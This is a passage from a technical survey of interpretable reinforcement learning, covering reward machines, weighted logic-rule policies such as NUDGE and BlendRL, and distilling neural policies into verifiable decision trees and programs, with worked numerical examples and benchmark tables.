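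However, a formula may contain too little structure to help. "Eventually have a bridge" gives a machine with a single working state, which provides no guidance about collecting wood. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) adds that people who write more detailed machines make mistakes and often prescribe an order that the task does not need.

Reward machines can also be generated from a planning model, which lists abstract actions with their preconditions and effects. For example, an agent that has to build a bridge can make an iron one from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope one from wood and grass in a toolshed. It can collect the two materials in either order, so there are four possible plans. Earlier methods built a machine from one plan. A maximally permissive machine includes all of them, so the agent can choose the one that suits its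 starting position. The best policy for this machine can't be worse than the best policy for a single plan, because every way of completing that plan also completes the machine.

The researchers tested this on three tasks in a Minecraft-like world, with ten maps per task and 10 million training steps. Agents using the permissive machine earned higher rewards than those using the typical single-plan machine but took longer to learn. On one map, where the agent had to obtain gold or a gem, the permissive agent and an agent whose only plan was to get the gem both finished in 60 steps. An agent restricted to the rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one restricted to the iron bridge never finished. So the permissive machine mainly saves the designer from guessing the right plan. It can only include plans that the model allows, so if the model leaves out grass, the machine will never guide the agent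 towards a rope bridge. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions.

### Machines learned from experience

A learning algorithm can also infer the machine from recorded events. Suppose its first guess is that reaching the office completes the task. The robot enters the office without coffee and the episode continues, which contradicts the guess. The algorithm then searches for a small machine that fits all the episodes so far, and eventually adds the state "holding coffee".

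A contradiction may only mean that a noisy detector made a mistake. Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, can therefore leave some episodes unexplained. It looks for the machine whose length plus penalties for episodes it does not fit is smallest. It also tracks an error for each episode, −log p, where p is the probability that the current machine assigned to the actual outcome. The error is 0.11 for a success assigned a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 for one assigned 0.2. The search starts again only when the average error passes a threshold.

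The agent's reward also has to allow for the noise, so it is the increase in the probability of "delivered" minus the increase in the probability of "failed". If the robot certainly has coffee and the detector gives a 65% probability that it has reached the office, the robot earns 0.65. This is reasonable if the probabilities are right, but otherwise the robot can learn to go to places where the detector wrongly reports an office.

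The first version of Prob-IRM, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), kept its Q-values in a table and worked only with discrete states. The 2026 version uses neural networks and also handles continuous states. Its agents did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent network as memory. The method assumes that the agent learns for certain how each episode ended. It also needs some successes to learn from, which are rare when rewards are sparse. A machine that fits the records may still be wrong. For example, if the robot always visited the mail room and the coffee machine on the same trips, the records aren't enough to determine which of them the task requires.

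### Machines written by language models

In *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), Bester, Rosman and colleagues had ChatGPT translate a description of a mail-delivery task into a formal language, then produced the automaton from the translation. *ARM-FM* (2025) automates the whole step from task description to reward machine. It also gives the policy a numerical encoding of the text describing the current machine state, so skills can carry over to states with similar descriptions. Parac and Ardon note that ARM-FM generates its labelling function from the environment's source code.

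Their own system uses a vision-language model to detect the events, and its language model wrote correct reward machines in 95% of runs. They compared it with three methods that have no reward machine. One imitates recorded behaviour, and the other two use the vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Best method without a machine | Machine with the model's labels | Machine with perfect labels |
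|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three triangles in order | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: six objects in colour order | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Robot: cube into drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| 3D room: three boxes in order | 21% | 74% | 75% |
| 3D room: three balls in order, never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |

Another of their tests suggests that the machine helps mainly by supplying memory. They gave the vision-language model shuffled images from the task "reach a triangle, then a circle" and asked it to estimate progress. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with the true order. When they split the episode at the triangle and had the model judge each part separately, the correlation rose to 0.99. Splitting made almost no difference for "reach a red object or a triangle", which needs no memory.

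When the researchers randomly flipped 2% of the labels in the grid world, tracking a belief over machine states instead of a single state also raised the success rate, from 55% to 79% on one task and from 70% to 85% on another. Experts wrote the machines for all these comparisons, so none of them tests the full process of turning a sentence into a trained policy.

### Tasks that require counting

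A machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit. Suppose the robot must collect all the mail, make one coffee for each item and deliver everything, and the amount of mail changes daily. An ordinary reward machine needs separate states for one item, two items and so on, up to some maximum. Bester and colleagues add counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. Their machine for this task has three working states and two counters for any amount of mail.

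If the robot collects two letters, for example, the mail counter rises from 0 to 2. Each coffee the robot makes lowers the counter by one, and the robot has made enough when the counter reaches zero.

The learning problem grows even though the diagram stays small, because the agent's state must include the counter values. To reduce this difficulty, Bester and colleagues extend CRM so that one step updates the estimates for many possible counts. Over 40 trials on a similar counting task, their method needed fewer samples than ordinary reward machines. The comparison favours counters by design, since the ordinary machines had to be trained separately for each count. On a task without counting, the two approaches performed about equally well.

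Counters also make machines harder to verify. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no general procedure can decide whether such a machine will ever give a reward. Bester and colleagues limit episode length, which removes this problem in principle.

### What a readable reward shows

The table for the coffee task shows that lava ends the episode and carries no further penalty. A reviewer can question that choice before training starts, which is much harder when the reward is buried in code. During a run, the machine's state shows which stage of the errand the robot has reached. But the table doesn't explain why the robot turned left or show how close to the lava it will drive.

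Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. A safe route takes 20 steps, and a route along the lava takes 10 but has a 20% chance of ending in the lava. With a discount of 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14 and the risky one 0.8 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.31, so the optimal policy takes the risky route. If the falls happen at the tenth step, the safe route is better only when the lava penalty is above about 2.3. A reader can't tell from the machine which route is optimal, because that depends on the length of the routes and how slippery the floor is.

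Learned policies also exploit mistakes in the machine. The table for the coffee task has no event for spilling the coffee, so a robot that drops its cup stays in "holding coffee" and earns 1 for reaching the office empty-handed. Suppose a designer fixes this by sending the machine back to "no coffee" after a spill, and adds a reward of 0.1 for each pick-up as encouragement. If the office is ten steps away, picking up one coffee and delivering it gives a discounted return of 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.45. Spilling the coffee and picking up another every two steps gives 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.53, so the best policy never delivers any coffee. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its extra rewards add up to the same total for every policy.

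Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that designers may forget to penalise harmful side effects and that reward machines do not generally solve this problem. A small, readable machine makes such omissions easier to find, but only if the reader thinks of the side effect. Bester and colleagues call their machines intuitive and support this by counting states, which does not measure whether people notice a missing state.

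Even a correct reward machine does not guarantee good behaviour. In the 3D room, with an expert's machine and perfect labels, the agent that had to avoid picking up a box still failed 42% of the time. The success rate alone does not show how many of these failures came from picking up a box and how many from running out of time. If the machine has a separate end state for "box picked up", a tester can run the trained policy many times and count how often it ends there.

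## Policies written as logical rules

A reward machine makes the task readable, but the policy that carries it out is usually still a neural network. A differentiable logic policy consists of readable rules instead, such as:

jump(X) :- close(X, Enemy)

The action comes before the symbol ":-" and the conditions come after it, so this rule reads "jump if an enemy is close". Each rule has a weight, which the agent learns from reward using policy gradients, as it would learn the weights of a neural network.

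### From truth values to actions

Consider a game in which the agent must fetch a key and avoid an enemy. Suppose its policy has two rules with these weights:

- 0.9: jump(X) :- close(X, Enemy)
- 0.6: right(X) :- no_key(X), left_of(X, Key)

In the current state, "close" has a truth value of 0.8, "no key" 1.0 and "left of the key" 0.9. The program chooses an action by forward reasoning, which starts from known facts and applies the rules to derive new ones:

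1. It multiplies the truth values of each rule's conditions. This gives 0.8 for jumping and 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 for going right.
2. It multiplies the results by the rules' weights, which gives scores of 0.72 and 0.54.
3. If several rules or objects support the same action, it combines them with a smooth version of the maximum. A second enemy with a closeness of 0.3 would therefore hardly change the score for jumping.
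4. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Jumping gets e^0.72 / (e^0.72 + e^0.54), or 54%, and going right gets 46%.

Every step is smooth, so the program can calculate how a small change in a weight would affect the probabilities. Suppose the agent jumps, the result is 1 better than expected, and the learning rate is 0.1. The jump rule's weight rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.54) × 0.8, from 0.90 to about 0.94, and the other rule's weight falls from 0.60 to 0.56. If no enemy had been close, the jump rule's weight would have stayed the same, because a weight changes only in states where its rule applies.

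### Rules built from templates

In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) used this kind of reasoning to learn rules as well as weights. A template specifies, for example, how many variables a rule may contain. The program generates every rule that fits the template, and training concentrates the weight on the useful ones. The program can also invent predicates, which are intermediate conditions that it defines itself.

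Jiang and Luo converted action scores into probabilities without a softmax. If the scores add up to less than 1, their method shares the remainder equally among all actions. Scores of 0.09 and 0.01 for two actions then become probabilities of 54% and 46%, whereas rescaling them to add up to 1 would give 90% and 10%. The agent can therefore become decisive only by raising some weights close to 1. Jiang and Luo found this crucial for getting readable rules.

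They compared the method with a small neural network on stacking blocks and on walking along a cliff. Agents earned 1 for success and lost 0.02 per step. After training from one starting position, they faced changed tasks without retraining:

| Training task | Rules | Network | Changed task | Rules | Network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack four blocks | 0.94 | 0.94 | Seven blocks | 0.87 | −0.98 | 0.88 |
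| Stack four blocks | 0.91 | 0.94 | Seven blocks | 0.83 | −0.98 | 0.88 |
| Cliff, 5 × 5 grid | 0.86 | 0.88 | 7 × 7 grid | 0.82 | −1.12 | 0.84 |
| Cliff with wind | 0.66 | 0.65 | New starting corner | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The rules transferred well because a rule about "any block on top of a column" also covers a fifth or seventh block. But the comparison put the network at a disadvantage, because three of the seven block slots in its input were always empty during training, so it could not learn about the extra blocks. With wind, the network did better than the rules from all three new starting positions, probably because the gusts had given it more varied experience.

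The learned rules also made some mistakes easy to find. The stacking policy moves a block from the floor onto a column at least two blocks high. It has no rule for when every block is on the floor, which is how the task starts, so the agent has to move at random until a column exists. In the cliff task, the rule for going right still applies at the right-hand edge, so the agent sometimes walks into the wall. But Jiang and Luo could find no meaningful interpretation for one of the invented predicates in the stacking policy.

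Generating every possible rule also takes a lot of memory and time. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which presents a rival method, reports that neural logic RL needed almost 2.7 times as much memory and 4.5 times as much time to choose actions. Its memory use grew exponentially with the number of predicates, which ruled out complex games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

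### How NUDGE finds its rules

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use a trained network to narrow the search. Their system, NUDGE, works as follows:

1. A neural agent learns the game, and the program records the states it visits and its action probabilities.
2. The search starts with a bare rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an enemy".
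3. It creates more specific rules by adding one condition at a time from a fixed list, for example "the enemy is close".
4. It scores each new rule by how well it agrees with the network.
5. It keeps the best few rules, extends them again and repeats.
6. The resulting rules get random weights, and policy gradients then adjust these weights as the logic agent plays the game.

To score a rule, the program treats it as if it were the whole policy. In each state, it multiplies the rule's probability for each action by the network's and adds up the products. Suppose the network jumps with probability 0.9 and goes right with probability 0.1. A rule that gives these actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.74, and a rule that gives them 0.3 and 0.7 scores 0.34. The program then divides the total over all states by how often the rule's conditions hold, so that vague rules don't score well simply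 because they apply almost everywhere.

In NUDGE, the network only helps choose the candidate rules. The rules' weights are learned from reward, so the finished policy can differ from the network's. But if the network never took an action, the search has no evidence about when to take it and picks rules for it at random. NUDGE also doesn't invent predicates. This avoids meaningless ones, but it means NUDGE can't express a condition that the list of predicates doesn't cover.

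### Scores and changed games

Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on three small games. In GetOut, the agent fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding an enemy. In 3Fishes, it eats a smaller fish and dodges a bigger one. In Loot, it opens chests with matching keys. All agents received lists of objects instead of images. Compared with a neural PPO agent, NUDGE scored higher in 3Fishes, varied less between runs in GetOut and learned faster in Loot.

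Without the guided search, the logic agents did worse than both NUDGE and the neural agent in all three games, even with 30 rules in 3Fishes and 40 in Loot, where the smallest NUDGE policies had 6 and 8, respectively. This unguided version stood in for neural logic RL, although it used a newer training algorithm. Training the weights also improved performance. In Loot, the trained weights scored 5.66, while the same rules with every weight fixed at 1 scored 0.51, about the same as random play.

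The researchers then changed the games without retraining the agents:

| Changed game | Random | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut with five enemies in a larger world | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
| Loot with new chest colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| 3Fishes where colour, not size, decides which fish to eat | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the rules generalise. The third row tests something else, because the researchers first replaced the size condition in NUDGE's rules with one about colour. They gave the neural agent no such information about the new game.

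NUDGE also played two Atari games, scoring 6,259 in Asterix, better than DQN, and 21.4 in Freeway, about the same as DQN. For these games an expert supplied the rules, so the results only test how well the agent learned the weights.

### Adding a network back in

Rules are poor at split-second reactions such as aiming a punch. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combine a logic policy that receives objects with a neural policy that receives pixels:

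π = β π_neural + (1 − β) π_logic

The blending weight β is between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. Suppose β is 0.9 when a monkey is close to the agent in Kangaroo. If the network gives punching a probability of 0.8 and the rules give it 0, the agent punches with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Weighted rules can also determine β. In Kangaroo, one rule favours the network if a monkey is close, and another favours the logic policy if nothing is around the player. Training adjusts the network and both sets of rule weights together, with a small bonus for values of β near 0.5 to keep both policies in use. In both Kangaroo and Seaquest, choosing β with rules led to about twice the return of choosing it with a neural network.

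| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2,696 | 2,794 | 253 |
| Neural PPO | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| Neural logic RL | 3,034 | 75 | 29 |
| NUDGE | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| Human | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |

The comparison with NUDGE is the most informative because both systems had the same rules. These rules deliberately left out punching, shooting and jumping over barrels, so BlendRL's network had to learn those skills. The BlendRL scores for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong come from modified games. Both games repeat the first stage and randomise the starting position, and Kangaroo's falling coconuts are switched off.

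They also tested trained agents in versions without enemies or barrels, and moved the ladders in Kangaroo. BlendRL averaged 187 in Kangaroo, 113 in Seaquest and 263 in Donkey Kong, while the neural PPO agent scored 0 in all three. BlendRL's scores varied widely, with standard deviations over 100. The neural agent failed in Seaquest because it had learned to shoot sharks but never to refill its oxygen, so it had no source of reward once the sharks were gone.

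BlendRL depends heavily on its object detector. When the researchers hid objects at random during testing, performance fell considerably, partly because an agent that fails to detect a nearby enemy may switch to the logic policy.

### What stays readable when the network decides

When β is close to 1, a reader can still see why the network is in control, but not why it punched instead of dodging. Shindo and colleagues add a heat map of the pixels that most affected the network's action. In their examples, the maps were noisy but highlighted relevant objects when the network was in control. The logic policy still produced clear reasons, but these could omit the monkey next to the player. A reader who saw only those reasons could think the agent was heading for a ladder when it was responding to the monkey.

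The blending rules can still reveal a possible problem. In the trained Seaquest agent, the rule that favours the network when an enemy is nearby has a weight of 0.98, but the rule that favours the logic policy when oxygen is low has a weight of only 0.02. Low oxygen therefore does little to shift control to the logic policy, which contains the rule "go up for air". Only testing can establish whether the submarine still surfaces in time.

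A predicate's name can also mislead readers, as on_ladder did in some GRAIL agents. Another Seaquest rule, with a weight of 1.0, is written to favour the logic policy when the submarine has collected all six divers. The function printed in the paper's appendix gives this condition a truth value of 0.54 with no divers, 0.73 with five and 1 with six. If the agent used this function as printed, the rule favoured the logic policy however many divers the submarine had collected. In their 2026 work on GRAIL, Shindo and colleagues also mapped the value of BlendRL's predicate for a nearby enemy and found that it was almost the same wherever the enemy was.

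Rule weights also need to be read with care. The published NUDGE policy for GetOut lists five rules with weights between 0.29 and 0.57, each from a separate set of weights that add up to 1. The rule with weight 0.29 therefore has less than a third of the weight in its set, and the list omits the rules that share the rest.

### How much the predicates contribute

In GetOut, Delfosse and colleagues gave NUDGE predicates for an object's type, whether it is close, whether it is to the left or right, and whether the agent has or lacks the key. A good policy needs hardly anything else. NUDGE discovered useful combinations of these predicates, such as going right if the agent has no key and the key is on the right, but people had already chosen which predicates were relevant.

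BlendRL receives even more help. GPT-4o wrote its rules, but mostly by translating into logic what the prompts already stated in English, for example that the player should go right if it is left of a ladder on the same level. Shindo and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o also wrote the functions that compute the predicates' truth values, but their GRAIL paper describes these functions as hand-crafted by experts, so it is unclear how much human work they required.

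These functions strongly affect performance. In the simplified Kangaroo game, a logic policy scored more than three times as high with expert functions as with unrefined ones from language models. BlendRL's successor GRAIL learns the functions for spatial relations, but it must still be given the list of predicates, the rules and the object detector.

### Changing a rule by hand

A person can edit a logic policy without retraining it, as Delfosse and colleagues did in 3Fishes when they replaced size with colour. But they made this change themselves, and none of the experiments with neural logic RL, NUDGE or BlendRL tested whether other people could find and correct a rule.

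The 3Fishes policy suggests that this could be difficult. Its "right_to_eat" rule applies when the agent is bigger than the other fish, while its "up_to_eat" rule applies when the other fish is bigger. At least one of these names must be misleading, so an editor who relied on names could easily change the wrong rule.

Deleting a rule does not necessarily stop the action either. If we delete the jump rule from this section's opening example, the score for jumping falls from 0.72 to 0, but the softmax still gives jumping a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.54), or 37%. To forbid jumping, the editor has to block the action itself, as a shield does. Changing a predicate's function can have wider effects than deleting a rule, because it affects every rule that uses the predicate.

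In BlendRL, editing the action rules changes only the logic policy. If the neural policy has a weight β of 0.9 and gives jumping a probability of 0.8, the agent still jumps at least 72% of the time, however the rules are edited.

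## Turning a trained network into a tree or a program

NUDGE uses a trained network only to choose candidate rules. Other methods use distillation, fitting a simpler policy directly to the network's behaviour. If the simpler policy performs well enough, an engineer can run it instead of the network.

The simpler policy is often a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. For the coffee robot, the first test might be "is the lava less than two cells away?". Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the action. A tree's size is its number of nodes (tests and leaves), and its depth is the largest number of tests needed to reach an action.

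### How VIPER copies a network

The obvious method is to record the states the robot reaches and the actions the network outputs, then fit a tree to them. But the tree will make mistakes, and one wrong turn can take the robot to a part of the building it never reaches under the network's control, so the recordings don't show what to do there. DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm, solves this by running the tree and recording what the network would have done in the states the robot reaches.

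Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAgger to take account of how much each decision matters. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network for a few episodes and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, picking states with a higher weight more often.
3. Fit a tree to this set.
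4. Run the tree. For each state it visits, ask the network what it would have done, and add the answer to the records.
5. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in tests.

The weight of a state is the difference between the value of following the network and the value of the worst action:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the robot has two actions. In an open hall, both lead to the office by routes of almost equal length, so their Q-values are 10 and 9.9. Next to the lava, the Q-values are 10 and 0. The hall state has a weight of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and the lava state has a weight of 10 − 0 = 10, so VIPER samples the lava state 100 times as often.

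Weighting the states changes which tests the tree contains. Suppose one test would correct the action in 50 hall states, and another would correct it in 5 states next to lava. The first test is better by 50 to 5 if all states count equally. If each hall state has a weight of 0.1 and each lava state a weight of 10, the first test scores 50 × 0.1 = 5 and the second 5 × 10 = 50. A small tree therefore uses its few splits where a wrong action does the most harm, and may choose the slightly longer route through the hall.

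Bastani and colleagues also show that measuring fidelity by counting disagreements can rank a worse policy above a better one. In a version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of cells. A door near the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end has a reward of 29.5. "Always go left" agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the door, which the agent walks past, so it earns nothing. "Always go right" disagrees at almost every step but earns 29.5.

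In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, later found that on the standard Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without VIPER's weights. They suggest this might be because the Q-values were poorly estimated or because they used a different kind of tree. The weights can only help if the network's Q-values are roughly right.

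*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams of agents. If each tree is trained separately to copy its own agent's network, the trees may not coordinate, because each one learns to act with teammates that still behave like networks. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and drops training examples on which too few of the agents' trees are likely to choose the right action. With trees at most six tests deep, it coordinated better than separately trained trees in three small simulated environments.

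### What a proof about a tree covers

VIPER's main purpose was to produce policies that a computer can verify. A tree divides the state space into regions with straight boundaries and applies one simple rule in each. If the environment's equations are also linear within each region, an engineer can write the whole system as a set of linear inequalities and give it to a solver.

Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. They asked the solver whether the ball could start in the upper half of the screen, moving down, and not be moving up again within 40 steps. If it can't, the paddle never misses. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added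 one condition at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the paddle never misses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

They verified properties of three other trees. Two of these control a cart-pole, a cart that moves sideways to balance a pole.

| Tree | Proven property | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, repaired | Never misses the ball | Under 5 s | Requires the game's exact equations |
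| Cart-pole, moving right | Pole stays up | 1.5 s | First 10 steps only, simplified physics |
| Cart-pole, balancing | Returns to upright after a small disturbance | 3.9 s | Approximate physics |
| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | Small changes in the input don't change the action | Under 3 s per state | Five states only |

For Atari Pong, they also tested a neural network with Reluplex, a leading network verification tool at the time. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and gave no answer for the fifth after an hour. These timings are from 2018, and the network was not the one the tree had copied. Small networks can be verified too, but the time needed grows steeply with network size.

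A proof about the tree does not apply to the network, because copying can add or remove errors. In toy Pong, the network handled the counterexample correctly, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether it fails from some other starting position. If an engineer verifies the tree but deploys the network because it scores slightly higher, the proof gives no guarantee about the network's behaviour, even if the tree's fidelity is high.

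The balancing task shows that a perfect score is not enough either. The network and the tree copied from it both scored 200 out of 200, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position. To get the stable tree in the table, the researchers had to copy, instead of the network, a classical controller that they calculated from the equations of the cart and pole.

### Programs that fit a sketch

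A typical tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold. A program can also do arithmetic and use earlier readings, but there are too many possible programs to try them all. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) narrow the search in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* with a sketch, a grammar that specifies the program's general form and leaves the details open. They call their method neurally directed program search.

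They tested it in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller compares a reading with a target and responds to the current gap, the sum of recent gaps and the speed at which the reading is changing. The search has to find the conditions for switching, the sensors to use and all the numbers. One program that it found for acceleration works like this:

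- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44. Otherwise it is 0.40.
- Acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

Suppose the car is on the centre line, its engine speed has just risen from 0.399 to 0.400, and the last five gaps add up to 0.21. The acceleration is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.21 − 48.79 × 0.001, or about 0.11. The last term reduces the acceleration because the engine is already speeding up. The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors.

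To find such a program, the method first trains a neural network to drive. It then generates programs that fit the sketch, tunes their numerical parameters to imitate the network and starts from the one that earns the most reward. In each round, the current program drives a lap and the network provides the actions it would have taken, much as in VIPER. The method then compares programs with a similar structure and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

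Searching directly for a program with high reward is harder than imitating a network, because a small change to a program can change its reward drastically. Without a network to imitate, the search found a program that took more than twice as long per lap on the easier of two tracks, and within the 12-hour limit it found none that could finish the harder one. The search failed on both tracks without the sketch, or without the network's actions in situations from the program's own laps. Removing the switching conditions mattered much less. Programs without any "if" were only 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easy track and about 6 seconds slower on the hard one.

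### Do programs generalise better?

Verma and colleagues found that the network was faster but the program was more reliable:

| Measure | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time on the easier training track | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| Lap time on the harder training track | 1:50 | 2:39 |
| Spread of steering actions, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Distance before a crash with two sensors failing half the time, easier track | 21 m | 1,976 m |
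| New tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

These results were widely taken as evidence that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with new tracks simply because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained networks with a more cautious reward:

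reward = speed × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

Here θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original reward used β = 1, and the cautious one used β = 0.5. If the car is parallel to the track and d is 0.6, the original reward is 0.4 times the speed, so driving faster increases it. The cautious reward is −0.1 times the speed, so the car gets a higher reward by slowing down until it is back near the centre.

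With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap of the easier track. About three quarters of these also completed one new track, and 69% completed the other. On the harder track, 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, and all four also completed both new tracks. These four were faster than the program on the harder track and both new ones. The program's success in 2018 was therefore not evidence that networks cannot generalise, although most networks trained with the cautious reward did not learn to complete a lap of their training track.

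Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in Karel, a grid world where earlier work had reported that programs generalise better than networks. They gave a simple network only the cells around the agent and its last action, which is close to what the programs received. After training on small grids, it solved four of five tasks perfectly on 100 × 100 grids, whereas the programs solved two. In a parking task, two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks handled all 100 test positions, but the networks had a slightly higher average success rate (18%, against 16% for the programs).

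They argue that better tests would require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as keeping a list of places still to explore. In their example, a maze with few walls, a language model wrote a search program that worked on maps of any size, while networks with memory succeeded only about 10% of the time. The comparison is less convincing because it was a single run and the program was written as if the agent could jump between distant cells.

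Programs are still easier to verify. Verma and colleagues proved, for example, that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This is much weaker than proving that the car stays on the track, which would also require a model of the car and the track.

### Measuring how readable a policy is

Distilled trees can be far too large to read. When Bastani and colleagues copied a network that controls the running robot HalfCheetah, the tree scored almost as well as the network but had 9,757 nodes. A person would struggle to read all of a balanced tree with 1,023 nodes, but could work out any single action quickly because choosing it takes only nine tests.

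In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure both aspects of simulatability without human subjects. They use the time a computer takes to calculate one action as a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. To make the measurements comparable, they first "unfold" every policy into plain Python code that writes out each addition, multiplication and comparison separately. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements regardless of their size. For a car that has to climb a hill, an unfolded linear policy consists of three sums such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575, and the largest sum determines the action.

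They distilled publicly available networks into about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The policies belonged to four classes:

- linear policies, which calculate a weighted sum for each action
- decision trees with between 4 and 128 nodes
- oblique trees of the same sizes, whose tests can combine several variables
- neural networks much smaller than the originals.

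The results partly agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations or networks. Actions were also faster to compute with trees. But judged by size in bytes, a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This fits an older argument that a compact network may be easier to grasp as a whole than a very deep tree.

No class of policy offered the best balance of reward and readability in every task. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, a small network was best by both measures. In Pong, a tree was best, and only fairly simple policies solved the game. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers. Across tasks, the number of state variables best predicted how readable a good policy could be.

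These measures are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they are rough substitutes for tests with people. A computer multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but most people find multiplying them harder. Neither measure depends on whether the variables mean anything to the reader. The earlier human studies mostly concerned models that classify data, so agreement with them doesn't show that a person could follow a policy through a whole episode.

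### Finding the best small tree

One response to the size problem is to set a size limit in advance and search for the best tree within it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) does this without imitating a network, by giving a solver the complete MDP and a maximum depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests and eight leaves.

The solver works with a quantity x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. If the coffee robot delivers its coffee once, on the third step, and γ is 0.9, then x for that move is 0.9² = 0.81. The solver looks for the tree with the highest expected return:

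maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

It does so under two main constraints. The agent must leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, after discounting, and x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree chooses a in s. As it searches, the solver calculates an upper limit on the return of any tree of the permitted size. When the best tree found so far reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no better tree of that size exists.

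Vos and Verwer compared this method with VIPER on 13 small problems, with two hours per run and three runs each. The table shows five of the problems. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 1 to the best policy of any size.

| Problem | States | VIPER, depth 3 | Solver, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
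| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The solver's trees came close to the unrestricted optimum in 8 of the 13 problems, and in 7 the solver proved that its tree was the best of its size. In a robot-navigation problem, a tree with 7 tests did as well as one with 68 that copied the optimal policy exactly.

In the frozen lake, the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The optimal policy often goes through the right side of the large grid, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the optimal policy's actions there. But a policy with only eight leaves can't follow that route and rarely reaches that side, and VIPER had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. In XOR, the correct action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, so testing either condition alone is useless. VIPER chooses tests one at a time,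 so it has trouble finding a good first one, whereas the solver considers all the tests together.

The solver's main disadvantage is that it needs the exact probabilities of the MDP, while VIPER only needs a simulator. The solver's running time also grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case, and two hours were not enough for tic-tac-toe. Research on such methods continues, for example in *SPOT* (2025) and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025).

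### Trees that people can edit

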